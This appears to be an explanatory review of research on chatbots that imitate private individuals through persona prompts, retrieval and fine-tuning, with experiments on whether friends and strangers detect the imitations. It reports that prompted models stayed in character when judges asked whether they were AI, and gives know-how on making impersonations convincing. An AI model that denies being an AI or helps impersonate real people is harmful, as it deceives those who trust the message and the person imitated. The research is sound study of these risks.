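# Using persona prompts to make chatbots imitate private individuals: how well it works and what harm follows

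## Persona prompts and people the model has not read about

A persona prompt is an instruction that tells a chatbot to speak as a character or person. People use these prompts to create language tutors, game characters and fictional companions, and some use them to imitate real people they know, such as a colleague, a former partner or a parent. Most of those people are private individuals with little or no public record, so the chatbot is unlikely to have learned anything about them before someone described them. Researchers have studied this kind of imitation since about 2023.

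In a harmless invented example, Ruth manages the building for a firm of forty people. For her farewell party, her colleagues get her permission to set up a chatbot that answers questions as her. They tell it what her job is, that she cycles to work in any weather and that she refuses meetings before ten. They also paste in eight of her messages, which are short and in lower case and often include the word "crikey". Someone then asks the chatbot whether the quarterly review could start at half past eight. It replies, "crikey, no, but the big room is free at ten". Ruth never wrote that sentence, and nobody told the chatbot how she would respond to that request.

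The chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly choosing a likely next word, given all the words so far. It gained this ability from its training data, an enormous collection of text that the developer assembled long before Ruth's colleagues typed anything. What the colleagues typed went into the prompt, the text that the model processes when it answers. A prompt often includes a system prompt, which is placed before the conversation by whoever sets up the chatbot and is usually hidden from the person chatting. The persona prompt is the instruction to speak as Ruth, and it can be in the system prompt or in an ordinary message. The profile is the set of facts, traits and sample messages that go with that instruction. The target is the real person being imitated, in this case Ruth.

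### Three ways a model can come to know a person

A persona prompt for Beethoven needs only his name, because the training data contain biographies, letters and two centuries of commentary. Some of this has shaped the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine its responses. *Two Tales of Persona in LLMs* (2024), a survey of the field, describes role-play as a way of drawing out knowledge already in the parameters.

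In Ruth's case, the knowledge came from the prompt. A model's ability to follow a pattern from examples in its prompt is called in-context learning. A program can also add text to the prompt automatically. With retrieval, it searches a store of the target's messages and adds the relevant ones before each answer. With web search, it looks the person up and adds what it finds. None of these methods changes the model's parameters, and the information is available only while the text remains in the prompt.

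Fine-tuning, by contrast, changes the model by training it further on the target's own messages, so that its parameters capture the target's writing habits. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) makes the same distinction between adapting a separate model to each author and showing one unchanged model a few samples of the author's writing.

Persona prompting means supplying information about a person in the prompt, whether by hand, by retrieval or by web search. It needs the least skill because the user only has to describe someone in ordinary language and paste in some text. *IMPersona* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025) used both prompting and fine-tuning to imitate the same people, and fine-tuning took more preparation. For prompting, an experimenter picked one chat excerpt of 15 to 38 messages, and the models could also draw on a store of the target's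 memories. For fine-tuning, the team took whole message histories, split them into conversations wherever more than six hours had passed between messages, and filtered out repetitive or lopsided exchanges. The computing cost less than five dollars, so the obstacles to fine-tuning are getting hundreds or thousands of someone's messages and knowing what to do with them.

Retrieval also used to need a programmer, but that is changing because commercial assistants now connect to personal message archives, as *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) points out.

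Many systems combine these methods. Guo, Zhu and Ye (2026), in *Individual Turing Test*, tried fine-tuning, retrieval and mixtures of the two on one volunteer's archive of more than ten years of private messages. Press coverage tends to call all of these "AI clones", which hides the differences between them. Those differences matter because a good result from a model that draws on ten years of messages is weak evidence of how well a model can imitate someone from eight messages pasted into a prompt.

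### What absence from the training data means

Ruth may have a staff page, a quote in the local paper and four restaurant reviews online. A given model's training data may include those pages, or the developer may have filtered them out. Even if the model was trained on them, a handful of mentions among trillions of words may be too few for it to learn anything usable about her. Under the working definition in Staufer's *What Should LLMs Forget?* (2025), a model holds a fact about someone when it has learned the link between a person, a property and a value (Ruth, employer, the name of the firm) well enough for a user to recover it. A person can therefore appear in the training data while the model holds no facts about them, and imitation depends on what the model holds. Staufer adds that models often group rarely mentioned people together, which limits what they can reproduce about any one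 of them.

Outsiders can seldom search the training text of the leading closed models, because the developers do not publish it, but they can question the models. *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* (Staufer and Morehouse, 2026) provides the best evidence on what this yields for ordinary people. In the study, 303 residents of EU countries tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on their own names and judged the answers. The model got sex or gender right 94% of the time. It got date of birth right for 2 of the 44 people who asked, and occupation for 2 of 30, although 25 of those 30 said their occupation was online. The test also made the task easier by giving the model the first two letters of the true answer, mixed in with twenty random pairs.

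A model can answer correctly about someone it has not read about. Eight participants asked how many people they had killed, and the model was right about seven, presumably because it tends to answer zero whatever the name. In a companion paper, *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits*, Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues (2026) explain that such results are hard to interpret because the output looks the same whether the model memorised a record, inferred the fact from a cue such as the name, pieced it together from indirect identifiers, or guessed what is common in the population. Participants who thought their name gave away their national or cultural background reported 50% accuracy, compared with 28% for the others. A correct full date of birth is better evidence that the model has read about someone, since a random guess has less than one chance in 35,000 of being right.

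When an ordinary person shares a name with someone famous, a question about the ordinary person can return facts about the famous one. Adding a detail to separate the two, such as "from Stuttgart", can push the model towards stereotypes about people from Stuttgart.

A model may also lack facts about a person that are easy to find online. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling for Pennies*, gave several models the names and affiliations of 30 consenting computer scientists, chosen because such people have plenty of public material. Without web search, between 0% and 7% of the facts that the models produced were correct. Three of the five models refused at least 70% of the requests, which makes that range harder to interpret, but DeepSeek V3 refused none and still got nothing right. With web search, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 0% to about 71%, though other models gained much less.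 Still, a chatbot that can't describe someone from its training data may give a fairly accurate account of their career once web search is turned on.

Before supplying any profile, imitation studies could ask the model for facts about the target that are hard to guess, such as an employer or a date of birth, with web search and any stored memory of past chats switched off. It helps to ask each question in several wordings, because small changes in phrasing alter the answers, and to ask the same questions about an invented name as a baseline. Staufer and Morehouse used 100 invented names and found that models gave more scattered answers about them than about 100 famous people. If the model produces specific, correct details, the study can't assume that the target is absent from the training data. If it produces nothing or nonsense, absence becomes more likely but not certain, because the model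 may be declining to answer, or its training data may include things the target wrote under a pseudonym. The check has to be repeated for each model, since large models recalled far more than small ones in the same audit.

Studies of ordinary people usually assume that the model has not read about them. *How Well Can LLMs Echo Us?* (Ng, Tse and colleagues, 2024), which presents the ECHO study, asked acquaintances to tell a person's answers from a chatbot's and assumes that the training corpus contains no information about its targets. That is probably right for the ten volunteers. The assumption would be riskier for someone with a long-running blog, because a good imitation might draw as much on the blog as on the profile.

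### Groups, known characters and individuals

Personas differ in how specific they are. *From Persona to Personalization* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sorts them into three types. A demographic persona represents a group, such as mathematicians or extraverts. A one-line prompt is enough for this type because the model supplies the statistical stereotype. A character persona is a well-known figure, real or fictional. An individualized persona is based on data about one specific person.

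The last category includes both systems that learn a user's preferences in order to serve that user and systems that reproduce a person's voice for someone else to talk to. Wellyanto and colleagues call the first kind personalized agents and the second kind personal agents. Only personal agents imitate anyone. Researchers also use the term digital twin for a model set up to answer as one specific person, usually from survey or interview data. Most digital twins are made with long persona prompts. One team put two hours of interview transcript into the prompt, and another used the answers to a 500-question survey.

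The types also overlap. A chatbot that has only Ruth's job title will produce a generic building manager. Adding eight messages and a few habits to the prompt makes the answers more like Ruth's, but on any subject the profile leaves out, the model has little to go on except what building managers, or people who say "crikey", tend to be like. A stranger couldn't notice this, but a friend of twenty years might notice at once, though perhaps not if Ruth is fairly typical on that point.

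### From Beethoven to ordinary people

Work from before 2025 is dated because its models are several generations old, but it explains why evidence on private individuals arrived late. Researchers began with famous figures. *Character-LLM* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned a separate small model for each of nine characters, including Beethoven, Cleopatra and Lord Voldemort, using Wikipedia pages as profiles where possible. A second model expanded each profile into well over a thousand invented scenes. Much of the difficulty was that the models had too much knowledge, so the team had to add scenes in which the character is baffled by modern questions, to prevent an ancient Roman from writing computer code, for example. With a private individual, the difficulty is that the model has too little knowledge of the person.

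*This Chatbot Sounds Familiar* (Cohen, 2023) describes RECAP, a University of Southern California system that imitated ordinary Reddit users. It searched a user's old posts for sentences close to the current conversation in topic, style or both, and used them to answer in that user's voice. Combining topic and style worked best. ECHO, which followed in 2024, gave a practical reason for imitating people who are not famous: their friends can judge the result, which nobody alive can do for a historical figure such as Cleopatra.

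Results from famous characters may not carry over to private individuals. *Mitigating Hallucination in Fictional Character Role-Play* (2024) reported that characters' answers became less factually precise when the prompts omitted names. Peng and Chen (2026), in *Rethinking Role-Playing Evaluation*, ran a similar test, replacing only the character's name in the profile with a placeholder. On a five-point scale of faithfulness to the character, GPT-4o fell from 2.88 to 2.79 and Gemini 2.0 Flash from 3.25 to 3.23, while Llama 3.1 did not fall. Peng and Chen take the drops as a sign that models scored better in earlier studies because they had memorised the characters.

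Drops this small could also mean that the models rely almost entirely on the profile, in which case private individuals would be almost as easy to imitate as famous ones. Or the models may have recognised the characters anyway. Harry Potter's profile still mentioned Ron and Hermione, and Peng and Chen acknowledge that such clues can give a character away. Only experiments on people who do not appear in the model's training data can show which explanation is right, and most of those date from 2025 and 2026.

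### Where people write personas, and what is at stake

Users can give a chatbot a persona in several ways. General assistants accept one in the chat, and some let users save it as a custom version, such as the OpenAI "GPT" that Ng and colleagues used in their experiment. Platforms such as Character.AI let people chat with characters, many of them written by other users. Companies that sell model access to software developers let the customer write the system prompt. People can also download an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, and run it on their own computer, where no service's rules on impersonation apply.

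Whether a chatbot's imitation is convincing depends partly on the judge, who decides whether a message comes from the person being imitated (the target). The judge may be an acquaintance of the target or a stranger. The result also depends on how researchers measure success, and pass rates and selection rates are not interchangeable. A pass rate is the share of single conversations in which the judge takes the chatbot for the target. A selection rate is the share of comparisons in which the judge picks the chatbot's answer over the alternatives, which may include the target's own answer.

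The people an imitation might harm include the target, the person who believes they are talking to the target, and the friends and relatives whose words appear in the pasted messages. This kind of deception is older than chatbots. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* describes criminal cases in which perpetrators sent text messages in their victims' style to mislead investigators. But an imitation can do harm without being convincing. A crude one that fools nobody could still humiliate its target if someone posted it online, whereas Ruth's stand-in could fool half the office without hurting anyone.

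## Why a model may imitate someone it does not know

The chatbot imitating Ruth turned down an 8:30 meeting in words she never wrote. The usual explanation for how a model can do this has three steps. First, the model learns in training how many kinds of people write, so a profile only has to narrow the range. Second, the model continues the habits it finds in the sample messages. Third, the reader decides whether the reply sounds like Ruth, which depends partly on how well they know her and what they expected before opening the message. There is evidence for each step, but most of it comes from experiments on types of character, not on real individuals.

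### Narrowing the range

A model learns to continue documents with no information about their authors beyond the text itself. To predict the next post in a forum quarrel, it has to pick up from the earlier posts whether the writer is sarcastic, well informed or close to apologising. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) describes this as inferring from the text so far what beliefs, desires and intentions a hypothetical author could have.

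*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from the AI company Anthropic, applies the idea to chatbots. In pre-training, the first phase of training, a model learns to predict general text. The essay argues that this teaches the model to simulate many characters, including ordinary forum users with their own styles and tempers. Later training selects and refines one of these characters, the helpful assistant. On this view, a persona prompt leads the model to simulate a different one. Marks, Lindsey and Olah say they are unsure how complete this account is.

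A formula states the idea more exactly:

p(reply | profile) = sum over z of p(reply | z, profile) × p(z | profile)

The left-hand side is the probability that the model gives a particular reply after processing the profile. The letter z stands for a set of hidden traits, such as being blunt, dry-humoured and impatient with paperwork. p(z | profile) is the probability that the target has those traits, given what the profile contains, and p(reply | z, profile) is the probability that a person with those traits and that profile would give this reply. The sum covers every possible set of traits and gives more weight to the likely ones. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) uses a formula of this form for tasks in general, and *PICLe* (Choi and Li, 2024) uses it with personas as the hidden variable. The formula describes how a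 model's output should behave if the model has learned its training text well, but programmers don't build it into the chatbot.

Suppose someone asks Ruth's chatbot whether the staff choir can rehearse in the lobby. For simplicity, assume that building managers are either blunt, and refuse such requests 80% of the time, or accommodating, and refuse 20% of the time. If the profile contains only a job title, and 30% of building managers are blunt, the chatbot should refuse with probability 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 38%. If eight curt messages in the profile raise the probability that Ruth is blunt to 90%, the chance of refusal rises to 74%, even though the profile never mentions the choir. The profile does state Ruth's rule about meetings before ten, so the chatbot can apply that rule directly, whatever her temperament.

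This kind of inference requires people's traits to be related to how they write, and to some extent they are. *Profile-LLM* (2025) reviews studies in which word choice, syntax and phrasing correlate with the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). In some of these studies, a program estimated people's traits better than human judges did, using only the words in their social media posts.

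Even a profile with very little detail can produce a distinct character. In *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2025) had a model take a Big Five test 300 times as each of five invented people. They checked whether a clustering program could sort the answers by person, using a score on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. When the profiles gave little more than age, gender and occupation, the program scored 0.73 across all five people, and fuller profiles raised this to 0.98. Most of the improvement came from telling apart people who resembled each other. The score for one such pair rose from 0.08 to 0.92, while pairs with very different personalities were easy to separate from the start.

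A few facts are enough to tell a building manager from a poet, but telling two building managers apart takes much more information. The people in this experiment were invented, so there were no real answers to compare against. The results can show that a character is stable and distinct, but not that it is accurate.

### Picking up habits from examples

The theory treats in-context learning as a form of Bayesian inference. In Bayesian inference, you update the odds of one hypothesis against another by multiplying them by how many times more likely the new evidence is under the first than under the second. In Ruth's case, each pasted message shifts the odds towards traits that would make such a message likely.

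Xie and colleagues illustrate the general case with a prompt that says Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, and ends with "Marie Curie was". The model continues with "Polish" because the examples fit a pattern common in short biographies, a name followed by a nationality. They prove that, in a simplified setting where one hidden concept generates each training document, the right concept comes to dominate the model's predictions as the prompt includes more examples.

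Two of the proof's conditions matter for imitation. The model must have learned the right concept, and that concept must be clearly distinguishable from the others it has learned. If concepts blend into one another, the paper proves only that errors fall as each example gets longer. Human temperaments blend into one another, so this weaker result is probably the one that applies to Ruth.

Some examples help a model imitate a person more than others. Choi and Li tested 99 personas, most of them single traits or opinions, by asking models whether they would say a given statement. Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, gave the answer that fitted the persona 65.5% of the time with no information about the persona and 74.9% with a one-sentence description. With three example statements, the figure was 79.7% when they were chosen at random and 88.1% when they were chosen for being typical of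 the persona and unlikely from the unprompted model. By the same logic, a message in which Ruth writes "crikey, who moved the skip" narrows the range of possible writers more than one in which she writes "thanks, see you then".

In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) gave small models up to 128 example answers from a persona such as a narcissist or a moral nihilist. As the number of examples grew, the share of the models' answers that fitted the persona changed little at first, then rose steeply, then levelled off. A Bayesian formula in which each further example counts for somewhat less than the one before predicted the models' answers on held-out data with a correlation of 0.98. That is a very close fit, but the models only had to answer yes or no for a single trait, whereas writing as Ruth involves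 many traits at once and far more than two possible replies.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) are the main critics of the Bayesian account. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, they tested a property that any Bayesian learner must have when the order of the data carries no information. Suppose a drug trial has results from 50 of its 100 patients. If a model invents results for some of the missing patients and then predicts the next one, its prediction should on average match the one it would have made without them, because invented results add no knowledge. Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 violated this property in some settings. Their predictions held steady over short runs of invented data but drifted over longer ones, and Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

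A chatbot's own replies become part of the prompt. If the same drift occurs in a chat, a long conversation could move the imitation away from Ruth even though nobody has supplied anything new about her. This is a conjecture, because the experiments used simple artificial data and models that are now several generations old, and because the order of messages in a conversation does matter.

More recent evidence also shows that extra material can make results worse. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Less Is Personal*, gave a model records of what a user had previously written, rated or labelled, and asked it to produce that user's next headline, film tag, product rating or tweet. Average quality was highest with five records and lower with ten. The share of cases in which the output was worse than with no records rose from 23% to 32%. On average, more evidence would help an ideal Bayesian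 learner, or at least not hurt it. The strict claim that models perform Bayesian inference therefore looks wrong, but there is good support for the looser claim that examples shift a model towards the kind of person who would have written them.

### Personas inside the model

Researchers can also look for personas in a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while it processes text. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open-weight models play 275 roles, from consultant and teenager to ghost and swarm. For each role, they collected up to 1,200 answers to the same 240 questions and averaged the activations. Only 4 to 19 dimensions, depending on the model, accounted for 70% of the variation between roles. The dimension that accounted for the most variation ran from roles that resemble the default assistant to those least like it. When the team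 pushed activations away from the assistant end, the models took on other identities more fully.

One of the three models, Gemma 2, also exists in a version without assistant training. The two versions had nearly identical dimensions. This supports the first step of the theory, because the model seems to acquire its range of characters from general text, before developers train it to be an assistant.

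These patterns could be a side effect of any disturbance to the model. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) tested this for four traits using persona vectors, which are directions in the activations that separate answers showing a trait from answers lacking it. Adding a persona vector raised the trait in the model's output by 3 to 10 times as much as adding a random direction of the same size or a direction computed from shuffled labels.

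A persona prompt may also change the opinions a model expresses and the choices it makes, as well as its wording. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) discusses an experiment on an internal signal for how much a model "likes" a task. In the default assistant, the signal is strong for creative writing and weak for writing a phishing email, but it becomes strong for phishing when the model plays an evil character.

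Still, researchers derived the persona dimensions from archetypes, so the few that separate a bard from a consultant may do little to separate Ruth from another building manager. Lu and colleagues found that their persona dimensions explained between 19% and 34% of the variation in activations on ordinary chat data, and they suggest that much of the rest concerns content and syntax. The unexplained variation may include some of a person's small habits of wording, but the researchers did not look for them.

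### The judge's part

An imitation doesn't have to be perfect, because readers have limited ways to detect it. In a study by Wellyanto and colleagues, thirty people in groups of three acquaintances impersonated one another in text chats, then described the clues they had used to detect impersonation. These were writing style, signs of personality and biographical facts. Most groups mentioned word choice, small features such as typos and emojis, and how diligent or sociable someone seemed. Few mentioned values. Participants reported these clues from memory, and the study did not examine whether they led to correct guesses.

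The odds rule that describes the model also describes the reader. Suppose one of Ruth's friends receives a message that appears to come from her. Most such messages are genuine, so the friend starts with odds of 19 to 1 that this one is, or 95%. The message begins "Dear all", which is unlike Ruth. If an impostor is four times as likely as Ruth to write that, the odds fall to 4.75 to 1, or 83%. The message also shows no knowledge of the evening when they got stuck in the lift. If an impostor is ten times as likely as Ruth to show no knowledge of it, the odds fall to 0.475 to 1, or 32%, and the friend now thinks the message is probably fake.

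A stranger who receives the same message doesn't know how Ruth writes and has never heard of the lift, so neither clue changes the stranger's 95% confidence that the message is real. But in experiments, the organisers often tell judges that half the messages are fake. A friend who therefore starts at 50% drops to 20% after noticing the style slip alone.

| Reader | At the start | After the style slip | After the missed memory |
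|---|---|---|---|
| Friend, everyday message | 95% | 83% | 32% |
| Stranger, everyday message | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Friend, experiment with even odds | 50% | 20% | 2% |

With these invented probabilities, a friend who notices the style slip would reject the message in an experiment but accept it in daily life. Experiments that warn their judges may therefore underestimate how often an imitation would fool someone who suspects nothing. In daily life, a message from Ruth's usual account also deserves more initial trust than one from an unknown number.

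Multiplying the factors for the two clues is correct only if the clues are independent. Ruth herself might write stiffly and forget the lift on the same bad day, in which case the second clue should count for less than a factor of ten. A clue can also help the impostor. If the message had mentioned the lift correctly, the friend would have been more confident that Ruth wrote it, perhaps by enough to outweigh the "Dear all".

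### What the theory predicts

The most direct prediction is that strangers are easier to fool than acquaintances. A clue doesn't change the odds if the judge can't recognise it, and a stranger can recognise almost none of the clues that separate Ruth from similar people. In the study by Guo and colleagues, strangers accepted imitations that the volunteer's acquaintances rejected. Strangers can still notice that a reply is too long or too polished for a text message, but those clues are signs of chatbots in general and give no information about Ruth.

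The theory also predicts that common traits are easier to copy than unusual ones. Suppose people with a certain trait are ten times as likely to write a particular message as people without it. If half of all people have the trait, the message raises its probability from 50% to 91%. If only one person in a hundred has it, the same message raises the probability from 1% to about 9%, and reaching 91% takes three such messages, or more if later examples count for less, as Bigelow and colleagues found. If a combination of traits hardly ever occurs in the training text, the model may not have learned the right "concept", in which case the condition in the proof by Xie and colleagues fails.

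Rare habits that are visible in the samples are an exception. Few people write "crikey", but the model can copy the word without inferring anything about Ruth. It has difficulty with unusual traits that it has to infer, such as a building manager's unexpected tolerance for noise. A chatbot could therefore reproduce "crikey", perhaps too often, and still get the decision about the choir wrong.

Finally, facts that nobody supplied will be missing or invented. The chatbot cannot infer what happened that evening in the lift from Ruth's job and eight messages. It can avoid the subject or make up an evening that sounds likely. *The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) provides the best measure of how often models invent facts. It gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 personas and set six tasks, such as choosing the person a birthday gift or describing their flat. A separate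 model classified 143,616 claims from the answers by whether the three facts supported them. A human annotator who checked 400 of these claims agreed with the model's classification on 95%.

Between 35% and 49% of the claims had no support, depending on the model. The rate also varied by task, from 27% for the most concrete to 59% for the most imaginative. Outright inventions were about three times as common as stereotypes. All 12 models made more unsupported claims about people who fitted a stereotype than about people who defied one, which suggests that models fill in more when a person fits a familiar type.

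These figures probably overstate the problem for imitation in one respect, because a model that has to describe a flat it has not seen can hardly avoid inventing details. The models were also describing a person rather than speaking as one. The study counted a claim as unsupported even when it happened to be true of the persona, so the figures measure guessing rather than error and include correct guesses that would go unnoticed in an imitation.

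The model's guesses may also make people seem nicer than they are. When Bai and colleagues generated 600 invented people and gave them personality tests, the characters came out more agreeable and conscientious than real people and much less neurotic. Telling the model not to idealise its answers reduced the gap but did not close it. Where Ruth's profile lacks information, the chatbot may therefore portray someone nicer than the average building manager, and her friends may notice that the imitation is unusually patient.

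### The right type or the right person

A serious objection is that the model may be producing a plausible person of Ruth's type rather than Ruth. When a profile is thin, p(z | profile) spreads over thousands of possible people, so even a model that follows the formula perfectly will answer coherently and in character as one of them, or as a blend, rather than as Ruth. Wellyanto and colleagues describe this failure as matching a population while missing the person, and work on digital twins has found signs of it.

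A high pass rate does not show that the model knows the person it is imitating, particularly when the judges are strangers to that person. Evidence that the chatbot does better with a profile than without one does not show this either. The model can learn from anyone's text messages that replies should be short, informal and free of bullet points, and that alone could improve the imitation.

To separate the two explanations, researchers can ask the same model the same questions with Ruth's profile, with no profile, and with someone else's profile. The difference in how well the model matches Ruth's answers between the first two conditions measures everything her profile contributes, while the difference between the first and third measures what is specific to her. That second measurement depends heavily on whose profile is substituted. Ruth's profile will easily outperform a teenage gamer's,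 but this shows only that the model can tell a building manager from a gamer. If the substitute is another blunt building manager of about the same age, a closer match with Ruth's profile is evidence that the model has picked up something specific to Ruth.

Liu and colleagues ran a version of this comparison on their headlines, ratings and tweets. They measured how much each set of records raised the probability that the model gave to the user's real output, compared with no records. The user's own records raised it by about 4% per token (a word or piece of a word). Other users' records on similar subjects and of similar length raised it by about 2.4%, and another user's whole profile raised it by about 0.5%. When the subject matter was similar, about three fifths of the gain therefore remained even though the records came from other people.

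Another of their tests kept the user's records but scrambled which response went with which situation. This gave a gain of about 1.8%, less than the gain from other people's matched records. The model seems to have benefited more from seeing how someone else responded to a similar situation than from seeing the user's own responses paired with the wrong situations.

The result counts against both the view that the model captures only a type and the view that it captures the whole individual. It may overstate how much of the imitation is specific to the person, because Liu and colleagues trained their selection method to prefer records that were distinctive of the user, and someone who pastes in a handful of messages makes no such selection. The tests also used headlines and product ratings, and a person's habits may show more clearly in conversation. A closer test would use private chats,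 a substitute profile from someone very like the target, and acquaintances as judges. If Ruth's friends chose the replies from her own profile no more often than those from the other building manager's, the chatbot would have imitated her job and temper but nothing more particular to her.

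## Experiments in which people judge the imitation

Since 2024, four research teams have tested whether people can tell a private individual from a chatbot imitating that person. The experiments are small. The largest covered 12 imitated people, and two covered only one. Depending on the experiment, judges chose between two written answers, said whether a chat partner was human, ranked six answers, or picked the real person out of a shared chat room. The results depend so much on the task that a percentage from one experiment means little unless the reader knows how that experiment was designed.

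### Choosing between two written answers

Ng and colleagues ran the earliest of these experiments, ECHO, in 2024. Ten volunteers each answered ten questions about their work, hobbies, personality, values, favourite books and films, and way of speaking and writing. The team gave each volunteer's answers to seven chatbots as a profile. Six of the chatbots combined one of three published styles of persona prompt with one of two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4 Turbo. The seventh was one of OpenAI's custom "GPTs".

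The volunteers and the chatbots then answered the same questions in writing. Half the questions were general, such as ethical dilemmas and logic problems, and half were about the volunteer's own life and plans. At least seven acquaintances of each volunteer looked at ten pairs of answers, each pair with one answer from the volunteer and one from a chatbot, and picked the one they thought the volunteer had written.

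The acquaintances picked the custom GPT's answer over the real one about 48% of the time. Random guessing would have produced 50%, so the imitation appeared nearly perfect. The other six chatbots' answers were picked between 38% and 47% of the time, and the average for all seven was 43%.

The design implies at least 700 judgements, or roughly 100 per chatbot. With 100 judgements, a result of 48% is compatible with a true rate between about 38% and 58%. The pooled average is more precise, and it is far enough below 50% to suggest that acquaintances could sometimes tell the difference. The breakdown by type of question is much weaker evidence, because each figure rests on about ten judgements. One chatbot, for example, scored 83% on in-depth personal questions and 23% on questions about interests.

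A bigger problem is that the judges saw edited versions of the volunteers' answers. The team corrected misspellings and standardised capital letters and spacing so that judges would concentrate on the ideas. That makes sense for testing whether a chatbot reasons like someone, but it removes many of the stylistic clues that friends rely on. Ruth writes in lower case, and if an experimenter had tidied up her answers, her colleagues would have lost one of the easiest ways to recognise her. The judges also couldn't ask follow-up questions. Ng and colleagues collected all the answers in advance because a judge in a live chat could expose a chatbot by asking it the time.

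The questions may also have favoured the chatbots. GPT-4 wrote the personal questions using each volunteer's background, the kind of information in the chatbots' profiles. The chatbots did better on these questions (42% to 49%, depending on the type) than on the general ones (37% to 41%). If acquaintances were drawing on what they knew about the volunteer's life, one would expect the chatbots to do worse on the personal questions. The overlap between the questions and the profiles is a plausible reason they did better.

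Ng and colleagues also tried language models as judges. GPT-4 mistook the chatbot's answer for the human's 91% of the time, about twice as often as the acquaintances did. Imitation studies that use a model as the judge may therefore be a poor guide to what friends would notice.

### Three minutes with a friend or a chatbot

In IMPersona, a 2025 experiment by Shi and colleagues, judges talked to the imitation. There were 12 targets and 114 judges, each of whom knew the target at least slightly. A judge chatted for three minutes with either the target or a chatbot, then rated the partner from 1 (definitely AI) to 7 (definitely human). Some of the set topics required personal knowledge, such as a favourite holiday, while others did not, such as whether a hot dog is a sandwich. The team matched the chatbots' typing speed to the target's so that it would not give them away, and varied the order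 in which judges met the different systems.

The prompted chatbots had a sample of the target's messages and a memory containing summaries of the target's past conversations. A separate program picked out relevant summaries for the chatbots to use. The fine-tuned chatbots all used Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model.

| Chat partner | Chats | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted, with memory | 93 | 5% |
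| o1, prompted, with memory | 90 | 13% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted, with memory | 96 | 25% |
| Llama, fine-tuned on 500 examples, with memory | 94 | 25% |
| Llama, fine-tuned on 4,000 examples, with memory | 111 | 35% |
| Llama, fine-tuned on the largest set of messages, no memory | 93 | 42% |
| Llama, fine-tuned on the largest set of messages, with memory | 108 | 44% |
| The real person | 285 | 71% |

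The prompted models failed mainly on tone. GPT-4o and o1 wrote polished, professional replies with only a few of the target's habits. Claude did better because it picked up abbreviations, casual phrasing and emojis. But all three were far too enthusiastic, which judges recognised as typical of a chatbot no matter how many personal details the replies got right. A short sample of someone's messages was evidently not enough to override the models' default assistant character.

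The fine-tuned models sounded more like the targets, but they jumped from one topic to another or reversed an opinion halfway through a chat. Shi and colleagues think this happens because real messages often respond to events outside the conversation. If Ruth breaks off a discussion of the quarterly review to write "crikey, fire alarm", her messages record the interruption but not the alarm itself, so a model trained on them may learn that she changes the subject for no reason.

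Memory raised the average rating on personal topics from 3.5 to 4.2 but lowered it on general ones from 3.5 to 3.2, partly because the model sometimes inserted remembered details where they did not belong. It also raised the pass rate from 42% to 44%, a difference well within the margin of error. The amount of training data made a clearer difference, although a small model fine-tuned on only 500 examples already matched the best prompted one.

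The judges rejected the real person in 29% of the chats with that person, so even a perfect imitation would be expected to pass only about 71% of the time. This may be partly because chatbots took part in roughly 72% of all chats and the organisers told the judges after each one whether they had been talking to a chatbot, so the judges could learn to expect one.

The judges also knew that the only alternative to their friend was a chatbot. They could therefore answer "human" whenever a message was clearly written by a person, even if nothing in it was particular to their friend. Shi and colleagues did not test a model trained on someone else's messages, so it's impossible to say how much of the 44% came from imitating the friend.

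How often judges texted the target and how much experience they had with AI both predicted their accuracy. Friends and siblings who rarely texted the target had trouble recognising the target's messages, even when the relationship was close. Which model the judge was talking to mattered more than anything about the judge.

Judges consistently exposed the chatbots by asking about very recent events, such as the Super Bowl halftime show, or about where their friend was at that moment. Asking "Are you AI?" did not work, because the models stayed in character. Web search would now help many assistants answer questions about recent events, but not questions about where the friend is.

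Most of the judges were computer science students in their early twenties. The chats averaged just six or seven messages, and for some targets the team had only 20 chats from two judges.

### Friends and strangers given the same task

In March 2026, Guo and colleagues' Individual Turing Test compared acquaintances' judgments with strangers', which ECHO and IMPersona had not done. It used one volunteer's private messages, which numbered 72,652 after cleaning. The researchers built five imitations on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. One used only fine-tuning, one used ordinary retrieval, and one used a more elaborate memory system. The fourth combined fine-tuning with retrieval, and the fifth combined it with the memory system.

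The volunteer and the five imitations answered 60 questions, half of them small talk and half about opinions and preferences. Judges then ranked the six answers to each question by how likely each was to be the volunteer's. Seven judges had been friends with the volunteer for at least three years, and five were strangers who had received only a basic profile of the volunteer's work, education and demographic details.

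The friends put the real answer first more often than any imitation. The strangers put several imitations first about as often as the real answer or more often, and they clearly preferred the imitation that used the memory system without fine-tuning. If the strangers had had no preference, the probability of a result that lopsided would have been about 5 in 100 million. For the friends, the corresponding probability for the real answer's lead over the best imitation was about 6 in 1,000.

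Friends ranked the two versions without fine-tuning lowest, including the one strangers liked best. Asked whether they preferred big cities or smaller ones, the volunteer chose big cities in two brisk sentences. The memory version without fine-tuning also leaned towards big cities, but its answer mentioned sometimes wanting to slow down and enjoy a small town. Strangers may like that sort of answer because it is fuller and more balanced, while friends know that the volunteer doesn't talk that way. This is a guess, because Guo and colleagues did not ask the judges for their reasons.

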